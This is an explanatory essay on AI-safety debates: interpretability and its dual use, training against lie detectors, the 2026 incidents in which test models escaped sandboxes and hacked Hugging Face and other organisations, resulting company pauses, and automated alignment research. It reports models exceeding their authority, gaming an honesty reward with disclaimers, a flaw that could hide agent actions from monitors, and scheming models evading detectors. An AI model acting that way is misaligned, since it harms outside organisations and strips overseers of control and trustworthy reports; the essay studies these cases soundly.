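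Other critics accept that people may lose power but disagree about how bad that would be. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* considered this loss a real problem but not an existential one by itself. By the commenter's definition, humanity would technically fulfil its potential even if one billionaire seized the Earth and killed almost everyone who disagreed with him, as long as AI still obeyed him. Another reader found this disgusting, objecting to the commenter's values rather than to any prediction.

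When Kulveit (2025) announced the paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, suggested that a peaceful loss of human power might even be good from an impartial point of view. He observed that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence and that few people now regret it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the decline of the English aristocracy, but as a warning that owning property doesn't preserve power when the economy changes quickly. An aristocrat who lost his estate could still work for a living, but they fear that people replaced by AI could not.

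## Interpretability research as a test of the positions

Critch scored ten fields in 2020 and gave interpretability a joint top mark for helpfulness, although he also thinks it can speed up the development of powerful AI. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI. Developers train a network by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are good, rather than writing its rules themselves, so nobody knows how it produces those outputs. People who fear very different catastrophes have reasons to want that knowledge or to worry about who else will use it.

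### What interpretability research could change

Interpretability could help people detect an AI's hidden goals, because a scheming AI can choose its words but may be less able to disguise the internal activity that produces them. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in that activity, such as one that accompanies lying.

Interpretability research could also make AI easier to debug. *On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, uses ChatGPT's flattery as an example. If developers could see which part of a model caused a fault, they could change that part instead of altering the training and hoping that fixes it.

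Understanding why a network works may also suggest a better design, or *architecture*, for the next one. Researchers can steer a model with representation engineering, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider a possible means of misuse.

People have proposed many other uses for interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) discusses predicting how AI systems will behave, and "microscope AI", in which people study a model to learn what it knows. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei writes that some decisions legally require an explanation, and that interpretability might help people judge whether an AI is sentient.

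Few researchers deny that these effects are possible, but they disagree about how large each one is.

### The debate over publication

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023), the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether findings from this research might advance AI capabilities faster than alignment. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by identifying the parts that produce it. A finding could improve a network directly, inspire someone else to improve one, or give developers a tool that speeds up their experiments. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but two recent papers on new architectures had drawn on interpretability work at Anthropic, as their authors confirmed.

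Hobbhahn and Chan didn't find it very reassuring that interpretability research had done little harm so far. They expected a tool's value for alignment and its value for capabilities to rise together, so the harm might have been small only because the tools weren't yet useful for much. They also expected a few discoveries to have most of the impact, so a series of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. They recommended showing potentially dangerous findings to a small, trusted group first and publishing other findings widely.

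The people they consulted disagreed. One thought alignment would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2, and expected that much insight to bring huge gains in capability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, wanted a large, open field and considered "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He thought research too harmful to publish was mostly not worth doing.

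Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported interpretability more strongly than almost any other safety research that many people could join. But in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he predicted that researchers would come across serious capability improvements before they understood enough to prevent a catastrophe. He wanted them to share their work freely within a network of people who had promised not to use it for capabilities, and to stop publishing once their work could significantly advance capabilities. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point, and thought open capabilities research was a much more urgent problem.

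Both sides cited the fact that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter concluded that publishing was good because it would speed up the smaller field proportionally more. Another concluded that it was bad because most of the people who used a finding would be working on capabilities, which is also the easier problem. The best reply to the second commenter was that an easy problem already has many solutions, so one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to a hard problem could be extremely valuable.

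A critic of Soares thought secrecy would do more harm than he realised, because tools improve through thousands of small changes made by their users. The critic would accept AI arriving six months sooner in exchange for tools that let every developer look inside a model. If a year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, as in the earlier example about ChatGPT, losing six months would raise the risk by 1 point, and the tools would have to lower it by more than that to be worthwhile.

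### Whether interpretability has improved AI designs

The main example in 2023 was H3, short for "Hungry Hungry Hippos", an architecture published in December 2022. Most language models use *attention*, which compares the words in a text with one another, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. H3 replaces most of the attention with a *state space model*, which keeps a running summary of the text and requires computation proportional to n log n, where n is the text's length. When a text grows from 1,000 words to 10,000, attention requires 100 times as much computation, while the state space model requires about 13 times as much.

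State space models before H3 were poor at language. Anthropic's researchers had identified *induction heads*, parts of a network that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. H3's designers tested state space models on this kind of copying, found that they struggled, and changed the design to improve their performance. Another architecture, Hyena, built on H3 and cited the same research on induction heads.

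*Interpretability externalities case study* presented H3 as a real example of a previously theoretical danger. A commenter, apparently Chan, replied that as far as he knew, no design of this kind had contributed to a state-of-the-art model. In his experience, extra structure that people build into networks almost always stops helping as the networks grow.

That reply is less convincing now. Later in 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, which simplified H3's design, and tested it on an induction task too. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine attention with a later version of Mamba. These are not the most capable models. Work on state space models also began before anyone had described induction heads, so interpretability deserves only part of the credit.

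Christopher Potts, a computational linguist at Stanford, argues more broadly in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that close study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. One example is research on *attention sinks*, words that receive a lot of attention although they contribute little meaning. OpenAI cited this research when it described a small design change in gpt-oss, the models it released for anyone to download in 2025. Potts admits that much of the work he has in mind was informal analysis guided by intuition, so whether it counts against publishing interpretability research depends partly on how broadly one defines the field. On either a broad or a narrow definition, interpretability research has sped up AI progress, but nothing suggests that this effect has been large compared with that of bigger models and more training.

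### Whether it would prevent a catastrophe

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, also thought interpretability might be harmful, but his main complaint was that it does too little good. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) argues that for nearly every purpose people propose, some other method would probably work better.

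He doubted that interpretability could find deception. A model might cooperate with people simply because cooperation is usually a good way to gain influence, and form no plan to betray them until an opportunity arose. He quoted a comparison with a factory robot, which needn't have a plan for what it would do in a jungle. Researchers might also misread what they find. A model needs an internal representation of lying to understand a novel, so finding that representation doesn't prove that the model lies.

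Charbel-Raphaël also argued that many routes to catastrophe involve no deceptive AI, so people would still be in danger even if they understood every network perfectly. He thought the research could also reassure people too much. He later quoted a report that one policy memo had called safety advocates silly because researchers had supposedly solved interpretability, a small example of the false confidence that Wei Dai fears.

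Ngo replied that nobody can foresee the uses of a scientific breakthrough, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ryan Greenblatt was more sympathetic to the criticism. He estimated that a full explanation of a model with a trillion parameters would fill at least 200,000 pages. He thought the mechanistic approach probably had to come close to a full explanation to be useful, but that less detailed methods could succeed without one.

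Rohin Shah pointed out that two of the objections apply to almost any method of building aligned AI. Any such method might also improve capabilities, and a model trained to satisfy a test may learn to fool it. He suspected that Charbel-Raphaël really wanted a very long pause in AI development. The essay does recommend waiting a couple of decades, so part of this dispute is about whether anyone should be building powerful AI yet.

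When Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his essay, he thought he had probably been wrong that useful interpretability research would be too dangerous to publish. He was also more hopeful about steering. He still believed that work on regulation and on tests of dangerous abilities had reduced risk more than interpretability had.

### What laboratories use it for now

Much of the field's optimism had rested on *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of "features" that researchers try to label. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said these had fallen short of early expectations, while simple probes had proved surprisingly effective. He also thought the field was probably too popular relative to other alignment research. He and his colleagues now look for uses that don't require a complete explanation of a model, because they consider interpretability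 good at suggesting causes of behaviour but weak at proving that a system is aligned. Amodei is more ambitious, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

Anthropic now includes interpretability in some of the safety reports it publishes with new models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, its researchers weakened internal patterns linked to recognising artificial tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Outward behaviour alone might not reveal this, which matters to someone who fears scheming. But in 2026 Nanda called such uses "experimental and non-load-bearing". He thought researchers had demonstrated only one important use of a model's internals, which was probes that detect misuse, such as requests for help with a weapon. The field's best-proven safety use so far therefore addresses Carla's fear, although many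 researchers joined the field because they shared Anna's.

The results can also be hard to trust. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues think the lack of a standard way to check such experiments discourages people from using the findings in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous.

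### Using the readings in training

The sharpest current dispute is about whether developers should use interpretability during training or only to check the finished model. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it would work on using interpretability during training. At about the same time it raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*.

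Goodfire's chief scientist, Thomas McGrath, explains the company's plan in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. If a developer trains a model on mathematics written in the style of a pirate, the model gets better at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. McGrath wants tools that show what a model is about to learn from each example and let the developer keep the mathematics without the pirate talk. In the long run, an AI with a written set of principles could choose what the new model learns throughout training, which would help give it good values.

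Critics call this "the most forbidden technique", a phrase from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. If developers penalise a model whenever a detector finds a bad thought, the model may learn to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Developers would then lose their check on the model just when they needed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026) raises this objection but leaves open whether choosing what a model learns differs enough from punishing its thoughts to avoid the problem.

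McGrath agrees that the tension is real. He suggests using one set of tools for training and a different, more thorough set for the final check. But he concedes that many of today's tools rely on the same assumptions, so they might fail together, and that every solution so far is hypothetical. His best evidence is a Goodfire experiment that used a probe to train a model to invent fewer facts. The probe could still detect inventions afterwards. This is encouraging for people who fear slop, but it is much weaker evidence about scheming, because a model that invents facts needn't have any aim it is trying to protect.

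Nanda defends the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), but does not claim that companies should already use the technique on their best models. All training rewards some imperfect sign of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to let developers use a model's answers as that sign but never its internal activity. The internal activity might show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason or only because it knew people were watching. He also thinks it is too early to protect interpretability as a final check, because nobody has shown that it is a good one and he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

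His critics reply that developers need at least one detector that has played no part in training. They also worry about the burden of proof, and one of them expects companies to adopt any technique that improves their products unless somebody has already shown that it teaches models to hide their faults. Nanda thinks adoption will be delayed because a large company's training systems are hard to change, but another commenter thought the change would take a few days.

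Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with the critics about today's language models. But his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) defends research on a different design. He thinks human compassion works partly because the brain rewards people for believing that a friend is happy. The reward shapes what people want, while a separate process shapes what they believe. An AI built this way would be under less direct pressure to disguise its beliefs, though Byrnes admits it could still go wrong.

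The two sides need to find out how much training with a detector reduces scheming and how much it weakens the detector. In an invented example, a fifth of new models are scheming, and a detector kept out of training catches 80% of the schemers, so 4% of all models are schemers that escape detection. If training with the detector cuts the share of schemers to 5%, it reduces the danger as long as the detector still catches more than 20% of them. If training cuts the share only to 15%, the detector must still catch more than 73%. If training only hides the signs of scheming, a fifth of models are still schemers and the detector misses them all.

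Anna would want good evidence about both numbers before agreeing to the training. Ben, who fears slop, would lose much less if a detector for scheming stopped working, and would benefit immediately from a model that invented fewer facts.

### Verdicts by effect and pathway

Most of the people in these disputes fear misaligned AI, so differing threat models explain less of the disagreement here than they did for human feedback. Soares and Nanda disagree mainly about how much successful interpretability would speed up AI and how much harm secrecy would do. McGrath and his critics disagree about whether a detector still works after developers have used it in training. Both disagreements are about effects, and experiments could settle much of the second.

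Threat models matter more when the comparison includes people who fear other catastrophes, but few of them have publicly judged interpretability research. In the table, a name marks a judgement that the person has made, and "inferred" marks one that seems to follow from the threat model. Critch gave interpretability a high score even though his fear of society-wide failures would have suggested a much lower one, which is a reason to treat the inferred entries cautiously.

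| Pathway | Detection | Debugging | Better architectures | Steering, including during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by a scheming AI | Amodei: good | Inferred: mixed, because it also speeds up development | Soares: bad if published | Goodfire: promising. Yudkowsky: bad if it trains against a detector |
| Slop | Inferred: little use for finding hidden goals, more for finding errors | Inferred: good | Inferred: good only if AI becomes more reliable as well as more powerful | Inferred: good if it reduces false answers |
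| Misuse | Nanda: useful for catching dangerous requests | Inferred: mixed, because it helps attackers and defenders | Inferred: bad if attackers gain access | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung: raises the risk, mainly from designers |
| Gradual disempowerment | Inferred: little use, because no system need have a hidden goal | Inferred: bad if AI replaces more people | Inferred: bad for the same reason | Inferred: depends on who chooses the values |
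| Near miss | Inferred: good if it reveals a mistaken goal in time | Inferred: good | Inferred: little direct effect | Inferred: good if it corrects a near miss, bad if it creates one |

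## Whether visible failures make developers slow down

Several of the disputes described so far depend on what AI companies do when they find a fault in their systems. Wei Dai's argument against fixing legible problems assumes that those problems delay deployment. If companies would deploy anyway, researchers should fix the faults they can see.

Until 2026, people argued about whether visible failures would slow developers down mostly by guessing how executives would behave. That summer and autumn, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had stopped some of their work.

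| When the company acted | The problem | Who noticed it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | A Claude model learned to cheat in training | Anthropic | One training run, which went back to an earlier version | Three days of training lost |
| February to June | Claude Mythos was good at attacking computers | Anthropic | Its release | About four months |
| April | Many of Claude's training tasks were faulty | Anthropic | Changes to the training tasks | About a month |
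| July and August | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Training of OpenAI models meant for release | Two weeks |
| July and August | The same break-in, and signs that Astra was dangerous | Hugging Face and OpenAI | OpenAI's largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| August | Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Anthropic, searching old tests | Higher-risk training | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |
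| September | An OpenAI model reached the internet | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days |
| September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | OpenAI | Its release | Unclear |
| November | No new incident | Nobody | The start of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that they also hacked four other services. The model mainly responsible existed only for internal research, so a rule covering only released models would not have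 applied to it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were the attackers. OpenAI found out only when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) pieced together this sequence in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

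OpenAI then halted several kinds of work, which it described on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It immediately stopped research that let its most advanced models run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed it again case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it with new security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted less than six weeks, even if counted from 21 July, when OpenAI announced its part in the break-in.

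OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, and says its stricter security delayed its research. A company that only wanted to look careful could have chosen less demanding changes.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down besides the break-in. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. "Critical" is a danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on what safeguards a model needs. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long the break-in alone would have stopped training.

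CyberScoop (2026) reported that the behaviour behind the July break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. Much the same fault was therefore present in May and in July, but OpenAI paused training only after the fault had harmed another company. This suggests that OpenAI paused more because of the public consequences than because of the fault itself. However, the break-in was also more serious than the earlier escapes, and the people who could have ordered a pause may never have heard about those escapes.

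### Anthropic's pauses before and after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic made this public on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

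In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for several weeks. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company said it wanted time to install live monitoring and isolate its tests more securely. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some tasks still awaited human review and others a better detector.

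The same post describes two earlier interruptions, neither of which followed a public incident. In February Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and continued from an earlier version.

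By April the company was producing new training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. The company banned changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks as faulty, and put those back only after repairing them.

These two cases are good evidence that a company will act on faults that only its own staff can see. But the first meant losing only three days of training, and the second stopped changes to the tasks, a smaller step than stopping training. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms and left flawed tasks in use. Anyone can recognise cheating once somebody has found it, but a search for faulty training tasks would not reveal the philosophical problems that Wei Dai considers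 illegible.

Companies can also miss a fault they are looking for. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. A fault that the audits missed could not give the company a reason to slow down until it had done some damage.

Google's case is less clear. On 18 September it disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. KTVU's list of the year's incidents mentions no pause by Google, or by Meta, whose Muse model had hacked a company during a test. The list is short, so this is only weak evidence that neither company paused anything. If Google carried on as normal from May to September, this would be another case in which a serious fault caused no delay while outsiders didn't know about it.

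### OpenAI's September pause and the shelved model

In September another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the company's second pause in three months. Both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

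OpenAI spent part of the pause having AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents reached the live internet by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. So a pause over one visible fault gave the company time to find others that nobody had noticed. Wei Dai expects delay to bring this benefit, although these were ordinary security flaws, which engineers already know how to look for.

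A separate review by Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found other flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

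The order of events resembles, on a small scale, the pattern in Wei Dai's argument. OpenAI dealt with the weaknesses it knew about, restarted its largest run on 28 August, and about three weeks later found one it had missed. The facts fit this account, but they also fit a critic's possible reply that OpenAI would have restarted anyway and that the September incident would have been worse without the new defences.

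On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to Reuters (2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Halting a release is better evidence that visible faults cause delay than pausing training is, because a company gives up sales by withholding a finished product, and this fault had appeared only in tests. But OpenAI decided to halt the release during its second pause of the summer, when releasing a model with this fault would have been especially embarrassing.

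### Where companies and the government went ahead

In February, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise it if other developers made no similar commitment.

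Six months later Anthropic paused some of its training even though no pledge required it to, so removing the pledge didn't show that the company would never stop. The new condition about competitors is more informative because it describes a situation in which Anthropic expects to continue despite a known danger.

A company that decides it has dealt with such a danger may go ahead with a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Agence France-Presse, OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and began the release two days later. At first it gave the strongest cyber abilities only to a small group of testers.

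By OpenAI's own measurements, Astra was much safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also had commercial reasons for releasing Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

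Wei Dai could say that the work on refusals and monitoring let OpenAI release a more dangerous model sooner. His critics could say that a company willing to release a model at its own highest danger level would have found a way to release it anyway. To decide between them, we would have to know what OpenAI would have done if Astra had still refused only 59% of the requests. Its earlier release of Sol doesn't answer this, because Sol was less capable. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework at the time, so even a strict rule in that document might not have lasted.

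The US government did not require any delay. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI. The same day, he and several AI companies signed a voluntary agreement under which the companies would police themselves.

The incidents may still have changed what the companies ask of the government. In August Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry. At the end of November Amodei proposed legislation. A few hours later OpenAI's leaders suggested flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Such a law could slow development far more than any pause in 2026 did, but the president's position makes it less likely to pass soon.

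### Delays without an accident

Anthropic's longest delay came before any of the summer's incidents. In April it said it would not release Mythos to the public because of the model's cyber capabilities, as Gizmodo (2026) reported. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost much of its lead by doing so. This is strong evidence that a danger that is easy to understand can delay a release for months before it causes any harm.

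On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) announced another delay. Anthropic had put off its next model's *pretraining*, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident or suspected incident caused the delay, Amodei says in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Anthropic had also stopped general releases of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

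So a company may slow down before something goes wrong. But by November 2026 any executive could recognise the dangers of unauthorised behaviour and the theft of a model's weights. Neither of Anthropic's delays shows how it would respond to a problem its leaders didn't understand.

Outsiders can't easily check the November delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is finished. Anthropic also released new versions of its products in September and November. The post still concludes that the delay is real, because Anthropic had mentioned it in October in its stock market listing documents, where a false statement could have legal consequences.

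The effect may be very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that six weeks without pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects more from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop more capable ones. He estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up while AI was improving very rapidly. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

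They disagree about how long to wait because they have different threat models. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that even the standard Anthropic aims for is "woefully inadequate". A six-week delay could seem responsible to Amodei and almost irrelevant to the other two, even though all three agree on what Anthropic did.

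### What a fix costs if companies do wait

The evidence from 2026 supports part of Wei Dai's assumption. Companies stopped work because of problems they could see, and OpenAI restarted its largest run once the required defences were in place. If engineers had finished those defences a week earlier, the run would probably have restarted about a week earlier, so in that sense the safety work brought AI development forward.

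The harm from restarting a week earlier depends on how much sooner dangerous AI arrives as a result. Suppose each extra year of preparation would lower the risk from hidden problems by 5 percentage points. If restarting a week earlier brought dangerous AI a full week closer, it would add about 0.1 points of risk. But if Lifland's estimate for pretraining is a fair guide to other pauses, a week's pause delays dangerous AI by half a day at most, and the earlier restart would add less than 0.01 points. Defences that could prevent another break-in might easily be worth that added risk.

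The calculation would change if the company would have waited for years without the fix. None of these cases tests that possibility, because both companies soon found solutions they considered good enough to resume most of the work. Leaders may wait a few weeks or months for a solution they expect to get, but these cases don't show what they would do if it never came while rivals moved ahead and investors grew impatient.

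Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the August pause as a good sign. She thinks developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, without fixing the length of the delay. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quotes her, warns that market pressure may limit how long such efforts last.

### Future events that would favour each side

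Wei Dai and his critics would both expect a company to release a model after fixing its visible faults, so more releases like GPT-6 Astra's won't do much to settle their disagreement. Cases where the fix fails or takes a long time will be more informative. If OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for a year because it still exceeded its authority, even as competitors released equally capable models, that would support Wei Dai's assumption that legible problems stop deployment. If OpenAI released it with the fault largely unchanged, that would support the critics, and fixing such faults would look clearly useful.

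Anthropic faces a similar test in January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that Amodei said the company will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. An extension would be more convincing if Anthropic said which standard it had failed to meet and let outside evaluators confirm it. If every pause ends after a few weeks no matter how hard the problem is, the companies are probably choosing the length of the delay first and then deciding that their safeguards are good enough.

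On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that companies should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It said they should work towards doing this with a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used for nuclear power. If OpenAI stopped a major run because nobody could write a convincing safety case, even though nothing had gone wrong, that would show that its leaders respond to missing evidence of safety as well as to visible failures. Hidden problems could then cause delays before anyone identified them.

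Evidence about how leaders treat illegible problems would have to come from a case with no accident and no failed test. If, for example, a company postponed a profitable system because researchers had argued that it would gradually disempower people, or that nobody knew whether it reasoned well about ethics, that would be a reason to doubt Wei Dai's claim that leaders ignore such problems. His fear would look much better founded if companies repeatedly passed their cybersecurity and alignment tests, cited the results as a reason to go ahead, and later ran into a danger that researchers had described but executives had not understood.

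## Whether AI systems fail first by deceiving or by doing poor work

The pauses of 2026 followed visible failures, but anyone who plans to hand alignment research over to AI also has to worry about failures nobody would notice. Wentworth and Shlegeris never settled whether the first AIs to do this work would be more likely to sabotage it or do it badly. Researchers have since given real research problems to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. Others have measured how often models cheat, hide what they did or seek power.

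### Research with a score

The most encouraging results come from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten common faults in small open models, including flattery, invented facts and deception. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour and received a score based on three to five public tests. It then tried again, often building on the other agents' findings.

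For all ten faults, the method with the best score also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

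Chen and colleagues don't treat the study as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing how it did. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. Chen and colleagues think the study supports having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

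The agents depended heavily on good tests. When they worked towards only one test for a fault, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. For all ten faults, the selected methods also made the models worse at following instructions, by about 10 to 12 percentage points in five cases. Chen and colleagues' check for lost abilities used too few questions to reliably detect a drop of that size.

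Ben, who fears slop, should be more hopeful about AI's ability to fix faults that people can already measure. Anna, who fears scheming, has less reason to change her mind. The agents' scores for deception came from MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. A scheming AI would want to pass that test, so a method that raises the scores might only help it pass.

### Research without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the same model on questions that no automatic test could mark. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would any submission.

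The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They also had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times. No review recommended acceptance, and many raised the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

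The study covered only two papers, so it can't show how often agents fail. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for running agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. Companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

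This supports only half of Ben's fear. The agents did poor work, but to count as slop it also has to look right, and these papers didn't fool even the AI reviewers. But the human graders had spent months on exactly the same question, and few companies could find such a reader for every piece of automated research. Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

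Kirgis and colleagues examined the records and concluded that the agents abandoned their best ideas and left money unspent because of poor judgement. Two companies' models also failed in similar ways, which makes a shared weakness more likely than two separate attempts at sabotage. Anna could point out that an AI trying to waste its employer's time might do the same things.

### Why the score matters so much

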